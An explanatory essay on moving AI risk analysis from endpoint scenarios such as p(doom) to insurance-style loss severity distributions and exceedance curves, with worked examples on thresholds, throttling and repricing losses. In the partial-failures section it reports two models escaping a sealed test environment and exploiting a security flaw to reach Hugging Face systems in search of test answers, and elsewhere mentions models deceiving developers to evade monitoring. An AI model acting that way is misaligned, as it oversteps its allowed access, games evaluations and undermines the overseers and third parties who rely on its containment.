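# From endpoint scenarios to full loss severity distributions in AI risk analysis

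## Endpoint scenarios, loss distributions and exceedance curves

Much analysis of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether a defined catastrophe, such as human extinction, will happen. A framing with only those two outcomes, that it happens or it doesn't, is an endpoint scenario. Insurers who cover hurricanes, earthquakes and cyberattacks instead estimate how often harmful events occur and how likely losses of each size are when one does. The second estimate is called a loss severity distribution. From the two together, insurers can calculate the chance that next year's losses will reach any given amount.

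The difference matters because an AI failure can do serious harm and still fall far short of the defined catastrophe. A company might withdraw a model that thousands of firms depend on, or investors might suddenly mark down every business tied to AI. In an endpoint scenario, both events count as "no catastrophe", just like a year in which nothing goes wrong. The amount of information lost this way depends on how much probability lies between no loss and the worst loss. The tools for estimating that probability are older than the debate about AI, and most come from nuclear safety and property insurance.

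### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) wrote in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each set of answers forms a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its damage. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives the example of a fire or explosion that has a likelihood of 0.01% and would cost $100,000 and injure two people. The risk is the whole list of such triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, with the scenarios chosen so that no event belongs to more than one of them.

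Sorting the scenarios from least to most damaging, then adding up their probabilities starting from the worst, turns the list into a curve. The running total at each scenario is the probability of damage at least as large as that scenario's. Plotted against damage, these totals form a staircase. Kaplan and Garrick smoothed the staircase, because each scenario stands for a category ("pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes), and called the result the risk curve. Insurers call it an exceedance curve.

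Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever the two products match. For a list of scenarios the formula yields the average damage, and in their view the risk is "not the mean of the curve, but the curve itself". They also drew crossing curves for two designs and pointed out that neither risk can readily be called bigger. An analyst can force a ranking by choosing a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of damage, and averaging those values, but this loses most of the information.

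An endpoint scenario contains one triplet: the catastrophe, its probability p and its damage, which analysts often leave unstated. All other outcomes go into a remainder with probability 1 − p, which merges every partial failure with the scenario in which everything goes as planned. Kaplan gave that scenario its own symbol, S₀, and advised analysts to write it down first.

An old objection to lists of scenarios is that nobody can finish one. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of accidents at American nuclear plants, worried about the accidents its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the analysis of any alternative to a reactor has the same gap. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, using the fact that nothing in the category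 has happened yet. That fact is much more informative for a reactor design with decades of operation than for AI systems that their developers replace every few months. An endpoint scenario is complete by construction, since a catastrophe either happens or does not, but its probability still depends on routes nobody has imagined, and the analyst has to guess at them.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the triplet to AI and finds that published estimates mostly stop at measuring what a model can do. A capability score measures neither harm nor likelihood, so it is only an input to a risk calculation.

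### The measures of loss

Frequency is the number of harmful events per year. In *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, Clark (1986) counted 113 hurricanes that made landfall in the United States from 1900 to 1985, or about 1.3 a year. Twenty-six of those 86 years had none.

Severity is the size of the loss once an event has happened. *Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Catastrophe Insurance Tail-Risk Pricing* (Kirke, 2026) reports a median loss of about $8,465 across 58,028 records of American storm damage of at least $1,000 from 2020 to 2024. The median gives little idea of how much damage the worst storms caused.

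A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of larger losses falls so slowly that a few rare events can make up much of the total. The tail index measures how fast the probability falls, and a lower index means a heavier tail. In the artificial hurricane losses that Kirke generated, the index is 1.5, so losses of at least ten times a given amount are only about 32 times less likely than losses of at least that amount.

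An exceedance curve combines frequency and severity. If L is the total loss in a year, the curve gives P(L ≥ x), the probability that the year's loss reaches or passes x, for every x. According to Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026), there is a 1% chance that the world's insured losses from natural catastrophes reach $477bn in a year. Verisk's figure includes all the events in a year, but insurers also draw a curve that counts only the largest, as Clark, Manghnani and Chang explain in *Catastrophe Risk* (2025). The two curves nearly coincide for earthquakes, which are rare and severe, but the yearly total can be much higher for tornadoes, so a reader needs to know which curve a figure comes from. Clark, Manghnani and Chang also warn that these curves are better thought of as "fuzzy areas" than as lines. Kaplan and Garrick had wanted analysts to show this uncertainty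 by drawing a family of curves. One curve might show, for each level of loss, the frequency that the analyst is 90% sure the true frequency does not exceed.

The return period is the inverse of the annual probability, so Verisk's $477bn has a return period of 100 years. Even if the risk stayed constant and years were independent, a given century would have only about a 63% chance of containing at least one year with losses that high. Nobody expects AI risk to stay constant for a hundred years, so for AI a return period is best read as another way of writing this year's probability.

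Average annual loss is the expected loss per year, summed over all modelled events, and equals the mean of the distribution of yearly losses. Verisk estimates it at $171bn for insured catastrophe losses worldwide and stresses that this is not a forecast for any particular year. Insured losses passed $100bn in 2025 even though no hurricane made landfall in the continental United States.

Value at risk is the amount that a year's losses will not exceed, at a stated level of confidence. At 99% it is the 1-in-100-year loss, which on Verisk's curve is again $477bn. European Union law uses a stricter level of 99.5%, which is the 1-in-200-year loss. Insurers must hold capital equal to their one-year value at risk at that level, according to *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page by the EU insurance supervisor, EIOPA.

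Value at risk is the loss at which the worst given share of years begins, so it doesn't show how much larger the losses in those years can be. Tail value at risk, or expected shortfall, is the average loss across those years. Verisk does not list it, but two of its published points give a lower bound. Losses are at least $477bn in the worst 1% of years and at least $606bn in the worst 0.4%, so the average over the worst 1% must be at least about $529bn. According to Swiss Re's *Risk modelling and risk measures*, the reinsurer uses 99% tail value at risk to measure its own capital needs, in line with the Swiss solvency test.

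Sly and Ma (2013), in *FAQs About Average Annual Loss*, divide tail value at risk by average annual loss to see how lopsided a curve is. A cruder measure divides the 1-in-100-year loss by the average annual loss. This ratio is 2.8 for Verisk's worldwide estimates and about 13 for a hypothetical insurer exposed only to American hurricanes, for which Clark calculated an expected loss of $9.0m and a 1-in-100-year loss of $117.9m. Verisk's ratio is lower because a worldwide total averages over many regions and kinds of disaster.

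### Two assessments with the same expected loss

Two invented assessments cover the same danger over one year. Assessment A gives a 1% chance of a $100bn loss and otherwise no loss, so it is an endpoint scenario with a dollar figure for the loss. Assessment B gives three possible losses, at most one of which can happen: a 10% chance of $5bn, a 1% chance of $30bn and a 0.1% chance of $200bn.

The expected loss in A is 1% of $100bn, or $1bn. In B the three outcomes contribute $0.5bn, $0.3bn and $0.2bn, which also makes $1bn. Anyone who defines risk as probability times consequence has to call the two equal. Adding up B's probabilities from the worst outcome gives 0.1%, then 1.1%, then 11.1%, and the two exceedance curves look like this:

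| Loss reaches or passes | Assessment A | Assessment B |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 1% | 11.1% |
| $5bn | 1% | 11.1% |
| $10bn | 1% | 1.1% |
| $30bn | 1% | 1.1% |
| $50bn | 1% | 0.1% |
| $100bn | 1% | 0.1% |
| $200bn | 0% | 0.1% |

A loss of any size occurs about once every nine years under B and once every hundred years under A. B's curve lies above A's for losses up to $30bn, below it between $30bn and $100bn, and above it again beyond $100bn.

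Now suppose an analyst reduces both assessments to whether a catastrophe occurs. If "catastrophe" means a loss of at least $5bn, B is eleven times as likely as A to cause one. If it means at least $10bn, the two are almost equally likely to. At $100bn, A is ten times as likely as B, and at $200bn, only B can cause one. Each answer is correct but uses only one row of the table. A $100bn threshold also excludes the outcomes that make up 80% of B's expected loss.

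The other measures also separate the assessments. The 1-in-200-year loss is $100bn in A and $30bn in B. Tail value at risk at 99%, the average loss over the worst 1% of years, is $100bn in A and $47bn in B. Every year in A's worst 1% costs $100bn, while B's worst 1% consists of the 0.1% of years that cost $200bn and another 0.9% that cost $30bn. Over the worst 0.1% of years, B's average loss is higher, at $200bn compared with $100bn in A. A single tail measure can therefore mislead much as a single threshold can, so it helps to know which share of years its author picked.

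The severity distributions leave out frequency. Given that some loss occurs, A's puts all the probability on $100bn. B's puts about 90% on $5bn, 9% on $30bn and 1% on $200bn, for an average of about $9bn.

B is not necessarily the better assessment, because it requires three probabilities where A requires one, and an analyst may have no good grounds for the extra two. A is also a valid loss distribution, whose curve has a single step. If the danger is all or nothing, A describes it completely and B includes intermediate losses that can't happen. The case against endpoint scenarios therefore depends on the factual claim that intermediate losses are likely enough and large enough to matter.

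### How insurers came to model catastrophes

Before 1992 insurers planned for hurricanes with something close to an endpoint scenario. They assumed that one hurricane, wherever it hit the coast, could cost the industry at most $7bn, as Karen Clark recalls in PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). A study in the Insurance Research Council's *Research Publications* followed two hypothetical $7bn hurricanes through the insurance system to see who would pay. Insurers estimated their possible losses from the premiums they collected, without keeping track of the property they had insured. Another rule of thumb, according to The Actuary's *Cat Modeling*, was to double the largest loss on record.

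Past losses were a poor guide to future ones because the property exposed to disasters kept changing. Clark's example was the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, which cost $364m, or $4.5bn in 1985 dollars. Some researchers thought a repeat in the 1980s could do more than $30bn of damage. Clark's alternative was to simulate 2,000 years of hurricanes, apply each storm to the buildings standing at the time, and estimate the whole distribution of losses from the results. In 1987 Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) to sell such models, but few insurers were interested.

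Hurricane Andrew struck Florida south of Miami on August 24, 1992. According to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026), AIR estimated within hours that insured losses could exceed $13bn, while the industry's own early figures were in the mid-single-digit billions. The final figure was about $15.5bn, about 3.7 times the previous record of $4.2bn, set by Hurricane Hugo in 1989. *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) counts nine insurers that failed as a direct result, and a tenth that failed because it had to help pay the claims of the others. Other counts are 11 or, for all of 1992 and 1993, at least 16.

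Hurricane Andrew tested only part of AIR's model. AIR already knew the storm's strength and landfall when it made its estimate, so the result tested its figures on property and damage. A single storm provided very little evidence about the annual probabilities, which an exceedance curve also requires. *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) argued that Andrew was neither a freak nor the "Big One". Six years after the storm, Lecomte and Gahagan still called the models unproven, but insurers were already relying on them. Insurers had seen how much a wrong worst-case estimate could cost, and Clark and colleagues describe the failures after Andrew as the point when the industry began to treat catastrophes as a serious threat to solvency and adopted the models widely.

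Planning around one number continued after the change. In PropertyCasualty360, Clark complained that executives had come to treat the 1-in-100-year loss as if it were the loss from a 1-in-100-year storm. Clark's new firm was selling a rival method at the time, but the Texas figures in the article support the complaint. In most models, the state's 1-in-100-year hurricane loss is around $40bn. A storm of 1-in-100-year strength would do modest damage on most of the Texas coast, which is thinly populated, but would cause more than $150bn in damage if it came ashore at certain spots near Houston or Galveston.

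## Where current AI risk assessments draw the line

The insurance executives whom Clark criticised at least took their single number from a curve. AI risk analysts usually have no such curve. They choose a threshold, such as human extinction or $1bn of damage, and ask whether AI will cross it.

An assessment is an endpoint assessment if its result stays the same when a possible loss changes size without crossing the line. With a line at $1bn, the result would be the same if the loss grew from $1m to $900m, or from $2bn to $200bn. An expected loss or an exceedance curve would change in both cases. An assessment can use a $1bn line without being an endpoint assessment, since an insurer may include $1bn as one row of a longer table.

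### p(doom)

The best-known line is "doom", and p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several estimates. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between 10% and 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put it at 10% to 20%, but said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

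These people may not be estimating the same thing. According to Axios, some use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It counts as survival a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, though that world could be doom on the broadest definition Axios reports. The paper points out that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability. Anyone who gives extinction a 10% chance must therefore give at least 10% to every definition that includes extinction, so two people who both say "10%" but define doom differently can disagree a lot.

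The period an estimate covers matters at least as much. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, while Axios gives no period for any of the estimates it lists. If the yearly probability were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year, while the same chance over 3,000 years would be about 0.0035% a year, some 300 times lower. An exceedance curve needs the probability for one year, so a p(doom) without a period cannot be plotted on one. A 2022 forecasting tournament used more careful questions, with set dates and separate questions about extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity.

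### Deaths and dollars

Lawmakers have drawn much lower lines. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds:

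- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

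Both laws state that a loss of equity value does not count as property damage. If investors marked down AI companies by $500bn, that repricing loss would not count toward the threshold. Throttling losses mostly fall outside the definition because a developer's decision to withdraw a model is not one of the listed incidents.

Both laws also apply the threshold to a "single incident", so thirty separate incidents that cost $100m each would not cross it, even though they add up to $3bn. The main question for accumulation is whether simultaneous failures at a thousand firms that use the same model would count as one incident or a thousand, and this is unclear because neither law defines "incident".

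OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, covers "severe harm", which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and a European code of practice. The new framework's definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1bn in property losses. The two dollar figures are at least a hundredfold apart, so a cyberattack that did $50bn of damage would meet the newer threshold but not the older one. OpenAI says that it wrote the older framework for the most serious risks and that its definitions may differ from the legal ones.

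Such thresholds are usually defended as easier to enforce than a severity distribution. Investigators can count 51 injured people after an incident, but they can't observe a probability. I think this is a good reason to put a threshold in a law, though it applies less to SB 53 than one might expect.

The law fines developers up to $1m per violation for failing to publish documents, report incidents or follow their own frameworks, but not for exceeding the threshold itself. Before an incident, someone still has to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". The threshold is also a political choice. An earlier draft set it at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

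Other industries enforce limits stated as probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Touzet and colleagues compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of the wider range of risks.

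### Capability thresholds

Some assessments draw the line based on what a model can do, without reference to the size of a loss. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is for providers of models that pose systemic risks. Providers who sign it sort those risks into tiers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable, based on model capabilities and fixed in advance. Providers choose how much risk is acceptable, but they can't loosen the standard just before a release.

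OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach Critical through abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

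In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It did not estimate how many attacks would follow or what they would cost. Those depend on who gets access, which targets they choose and how well the safeguards work. Murray and colleagues find that company frameworks generally lack such estimates.

The table lists the lines from most to least severe, with the capability thresholds at the end because they have no loss attached.

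| Line | Harm to people | Financial loss | Probability attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(doom), strictest use | Human extinction | None stated | Yes, often without a period |
| p(doom), looser uses | Near-extinction, collapse of civilisation, or loss of autonomy or control | None stated | Yes, often without a period |
| "Severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No |
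| "Systemic risk" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead in one incident | $1bn in property losses in one incident | No |
| "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1bn in property damage in one incident | No |
| Systemic risk tiers in the EU code | None required | None required | None required |
| High and Critical capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | None | None | No |

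### What a threshold adds to a curve

A loss threshold with a yearly probability fixes one point on an exceedance curve. Suppose an analyst estimates a 2% chance that next year's AI losses reach $1bn. The curve can never rise as losses get larger, so the chance is at least 2% for any smaller amount and at most 2% for any larger one. The average annual loss must be at least 2% of $1bn, or $20m. The estimate puts no upper limit on that average because it doesn't limit how far losses could exceed $1bn.

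A complete point on the curve needs a loss size and a probability over a stated period, and none of the lines in the table supplies both. The two state laws specify a size but no probability, while p(doom) is a probability with no dollar amount and often no time period. A capability threshold specifies neither a size nor a probability, although crossing one may be a good reason to revise the whole curve.

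Estimating the probability of an incident that meets the Californian definition would not quite give a point on a curve of dollar losses, because an incident can meet the definition through deaths and injuries or through property damage. That probability is therefore only an upper limit on the probability that one of the listed incidents does more than $1bn in damage.

Murray and colleagues want risk models to support claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages". Each such claim gives one point on the loss exceedance curve. Another of their examples, 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1bn, is about the average loss, so it doesn't give a point on the curve.

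Relying on a single line can lead to three separate errors: counting losses below it as zero, treating all losses above it as the same size, and looking only for evidence about the line.

### Losses below the line

Suppose AI incidents costing $100m each happen ten times a year on average, and a $50bn disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. The smaller incidents have an expected cost of $1bn a year, and the disaster adds $0.5bn. An assessment that covers only incidents of $1bn or more would report the 1% chance of disaster but miss two-thirds of the expected loss.

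Defenders of endpoint scenarios can reply that giving a probability of catastrophe does not imply that milder outcomes are harmless. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% leaves open what happens in the other 80% to 90% of cases. OpenAI makes a similar point in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, explaining that its other safety measures address many lesser harms and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

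The reply is right about what the number means, but it is a mistake to use the number for a decision that also depends on smaller losses, such as how much capital an insurer should hold. Dividing the work, as OpenAI does, avoids this mistake only if someone also estimates the lesser harms, and the footnote gives no figures for them.

### Losses above the line

SB 53 classes an incident as catastrophic whether it does $1.1bn of damage or $500bn. Likewise, OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so the same category includes a new biological threat, which OpenAI warns in its framework could kill millions.

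Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who studies extreme events, explained why this matters in *On the Statistical Differences Between Binary Forecasts and Real-World Payoffs* (2020). A binary forecast is about whether something will happen, while a payoff usually depends on how much of it happens. For a loss L and a line K, the expected loss from outcomes at or above the line is

P(L ≥ K) × E[L | L ≥ K],

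where the second factor is the average size of the losses that reach the line. A binary forecast supplies only the first factor.

The omission hardly matters when tails are thin. On a bell curve, values more than three standard deviations above the mean average about 3.28 standard deviations above it, only 9% beyond the line. At five standard deviations, the excess is about 4%. So someone who knows the probability of crossing a distant line on a bell curve also knows nearly everything about the size of the outcome.

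With heavy tails this is no longer true. If losses above the line follow a power law with tail index α, and α is greater than 1, their average is K × α/(α − 1), however high the line is. For the 2% chance of reaching $1bn, the results are:

| Tail index | Average loss once the line is reached | Contribution to expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5bn | $30m |
| 1.5 | $3bn | $60m |
| 1.1 | $11bn | $220m |
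| 1 or less | No finite average | No finite value |

The forecast of 2% can be exactly right in every row, and a forecaster's track record would not show the difference. The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a single forecast can't exceed 1, but the error in dollars has no such limit. Conversely, a trader can be wrong about most bets and still make money if the few successes pay enough.

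Taleb's argument is weaker when outcomes beyond the line can't vary much. Extinction is the clearest case, since no larger loss of human life is possible, and some philosophers also argue on moral grounds for treating it separately. Taleb's argument also doesn't apply to a contract that pays a fixed sum once losses pass a trigger. But for the $1bn and 50-person lines, outcomes above the line range from a bad industrial accident to a pandemic, so the probability of crossing the line is a poor guide to the expected harm.

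### Evidence about smaller losses

Drawing a line also affects what analysts measure. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it has a plausible and measurable route to severe harm. The harm must also be one that the tools of 2021 could not cause in the same way, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria are sensible for choosing which extreme risks to test, but the resulting tests produce little information about service outages, restricted models or damage that builds up slowly.

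Events in the summer of 2026 caused a loss of the kind that such tests miss. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after early signs of Astra's abilities and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount, and none of the thresholds in the table would have required one.

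SB 53 also requires developers to report some incidents that fall below its threshold for catastrophic risk. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and the category includes a loss of control that injures a single person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours. California must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, and New York from 2028.

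These reports will be more useful for frequency than for severity. A loss of control that costs $900m but injures nobody is not reportable unless the model also deceived its developer in that way. The same is true of a theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition that includes thefts of weights that cause only property damage. According to AGORA's text of the law, a report must state the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it need not state the size of the loss.

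## Choosing what counts as a loss

Even if California and New York required developers to report the cost of every incident, an analyst could not just add up the reports. An outage at an AI provider might cost a customer $5m, cost that customer's insurer $3m and bring a rival provider $1m in extra profit, and all three figures can be correct. Before estimating a loss severity distribution, an analyst has to decide whose losses to count, in what unit, over what period and against what baseline.

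### Whose loss, and in which year

An insurer mainly needs to know what it will have to pay. Suppose the customer in this example bears the first $1m of any outage loss and the policy then pays up to $3m. Of the $5m loss, the insurer pays $3m and the customer bears $2m. Adding the insurer's $3m to the original $5m would count the same money twice. A government that cares about everyone equally would subtract the rival's $1m gain from the $5m, leaving a net loss of $4m.

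Insurers can also miss losses by counting only those covered by one type of policy. The trade journalist Martin Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, describes four scenarios from the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty AI output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. Each involves different insurance policies, so a severity curve based only on cyber policies could leave out much of what an insurer owes.

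Whether the fraud counts as a loss is also a moral question, since the victim's money still exists and the thief has it. Most people would count it as a loss because they give the thief's gain no weight, and an analyst who does the same should say so.

An exceedance curve covers one year, but the damage from an event can last for several. The simplest rule is to assign all of an event's losses to the year in which it begins, up to a fixed cutoff such as three years. A market crash in December 2026 that lowered output until 2028 would count entirely toward 2026. The rule works badly for damage that builds up slowly, such as a gradual loss of skills, because such damage has no clear starting date.

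### From exposure to incremental loss

The amount of money an AI system handles is usually far larger than the amount it could lose. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, therefore distinguishes five quantities. One of its examples is a hypothetical customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The table applies the five quantities to a similar agent at an imaginary retailer. This agent makes 2 million refund decisions a year, averaging $100 each. One year, a faulty update gives it the wrong refund policy.

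| Quantity | Meaning | Retailer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total business exposure | Everything the activity puts at risk, with or without AI | 2 million decisions, $200m |
| AI-influenced exposure | Decisions that the system's output influenced | 800,000 decisions, $80m |
| Affected decisions | Decisions touched by a failure, whether or not harm followed | 10,000 decisions, $1m |
| Harmed decisions | Decisions in which the failure caused harm | 2,000 wrong refunds, $200,000 |
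| Incremental loss | Loss with the system minus loss in a stated baseline | $120,000 |

The last figure assumes that the retailer recovers $50,000 of the wrong refunds and its human staff would have wrongly paid $30,000 on the same cases. The total exposure is almost 1,700 times the incremental loss.

Srivastava also breaks the expected loss per decision into three factors:

E[L] = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

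Here F is a failure, H is harm that gets past the system's controls, and S is the size of that harm. For the retailer, 1.25% of the agent's decisions involve a failure, 20% of those failures cause harm, and the average harm is $100. Multiplying these gives an average loss of 25 cents per decision, or $200,000 over 800,000 decisions, before accounting for recoveries and the baseline. A better check on refunds would reduce the share of failures that cause harm without making the agent any less likely to fail.

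The choice of baseline can change even the sign of the result. If human staff would have wrongly paid $180,000 on these cases, the incremental loss is −$30,000, and the retailer is better off with the faulty agent than with its staff. If the baseline is instead the same agent without the faulty update, and it would have wrongly paid $10,000, the loss is $140,000 regardless of how the staff would have performed. The human baseline is right for deciding whether to use AI at all. A loss severity distribution describes losses from harmful events, so the better baseline for it is the same world without the event.

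R-BED evaluates one configured system at a time, so it offers little help in choosing what counts as a loss from a market crash or from a model that thousands of firms share. Srivastava says that nobody has validated any part of it empirically. Its five quantities don't depend on the rest of the method, though, and they are useful wherever a report quotes the value "at risk" from AI.

Losses can be hard to measure. Hinton quotes Joani Green of S-RM, who says ordinary computer logs may not be enough to reconstruct an AI incident. A firm that doesn't record its system's prompts and actions may know how many decisions the system made but not which ones a failure affected.

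### Partial failures

A partial failure does some damage without leading to the defined catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed an example in July 2026. According to Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026), two of the company's models broke out of a sealed test environment and gained access to the internet. Without human direction, they then exploited a security flaw to reach the systems of Hugging Face, the AI hosting company, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

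The incident clearly counts toward the frequency of harmful events, but its severity is harder to establish. The models reached Hugging Face's systems, so those systems were affected in R-BED's sense. The harm depends on what followed, such as staff time spent on the investigation, repairs, or damage to users whose data the models could read.

OpenAI had losses too, but it paused training for two weeks because of both the Hugging Face breach and early signs of how capable its Astra model was. If Astra's abilities alone would have led to a one-week pause, only the second week counts as a loss from the breach. Attributing the whole delay to the breach, and then again to a separate entry for precautions about Astra, would count it twice.

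When the cost of a known incident is missing, entering zero is the worst choice. Srivastava requires either an upper bound or an explicit statement that no estimate is possible. The incident can still count toward the estimated number of events per year, while severity is estimated from incidents with known costs. This assumes that incidents with unknown costs are about as severe as the others, which may be wrong if companies are more likely to publish small costs than large ones.

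### Throttling losses

A throttling loss can occur without any failure by the customer. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, and that the company responded by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud division to cut off "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026). Access returned on July 1, 19 days later.

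It would be easy to overstate the loss by counting all the work that customers did with the two models. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, so few customers could have rebuilt their operations around it. The loss to customers is roughly

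customers × days × (daily value of the withdrawn model − daily value of the best substitute) + switching costs.

Without a measured cost to customers, an estimate has to rest on assumptions. Suppose 10,000 firms each got $1,000 of value a day from the withdrawn models and could get $900 from a substitute. Over 19 days, the gross value of the withdrawn models is $190m, but firms using the substitute lose only $19m. If each firm also spent $2,000 on switching to the substitute and $2,000 on switching back, the total loss rises by $40m to $59m. Most of that loss comes from switching, so a two-day outage could still cost $42m if every firm switched both ways.

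The loss would be much larger if firms had used the model for a year, or if its substitutes disappeared at the same time. The second case is a form of accumulation. According to LBC, Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but even then older models would presumably have remained available. A shared fault that took down several providers at once could leave customers without any substitute, and the loss would approach the gross value.

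Whether a delayed release counts as a loss depends on the baseline. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. Other customers kept the service they were using, so their loss is zero relative to that service, but relative to an on-schedule release they lost any extra value the model would have given them during the delay. I would count such delays only when the provider had announced a date or customers had spent money expecting one, because otherwise every model that does not yet exist would count as a loss.

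Whether the provider's lost revenue counts as a loss depends on whose losses are being measured. A customer who fell back on Opus 4.8 kept paying Anthropic. If a customer moved to a competitor, the lost revenue is a loss for an investor in Anthropic but mostly a transfer for society, because the competitor gained it.

### When a restriction prevents something worse

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government issued the order over a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow. The government lifted the controls after the company added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. If the order prevented a serious cyberattack, it seems odd to count its cost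 as a loss caused by AI.

The customers' costs are real, and leaving them out would make every precaution look free. But counting only those costs would make precautions look purely harmful. The distribution should therefore include the $59m as a throttling loss and reflect the protection as a lower probability of cyberattacks. Subtracting the avoided cyberattack losses from the $59m as well would count the benefit twice.

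Comparing the exceedance curves with and without the restriction shows whether it was worthwhile. The restriction raises the probability of small losses and lowers the probability of large ones. On expected loss alone, a $59m restriction breaks even if it cuts the chance of a $10bn attack by 0.59 percentage points. A government especially worried about large losses might accept a smaller reduction. An endpoint scenario would show the fall in the probability of catastrophe but omit the $59m cost.

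The order's benefit is hard to estimate because nobody can observe an attack that didn't happen. Outsiders also could not read the order, which the government had not made public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). An analyst should therefore give a range for the benefit, and because Anthropic considered the flaw narrow, the range should probably include zero.

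The reason for a restriction matters less to some users of the curve. Depending on the policy's wording, an insurer that covers business lost during an outage may owe the same amount whether the provider withdrew a model as a precaution or a server failed. Marking each throttling loss as precautionary or accidental lets insurers and governments use the same data.

### Repricing losses

Repricing could be the largest of the three kinds of loss. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund, writes that AI share prices could fall because of events such as disappointing revenue or earnings at AI developers, cyberattacks, or alarming incidents involving the most advanced models.

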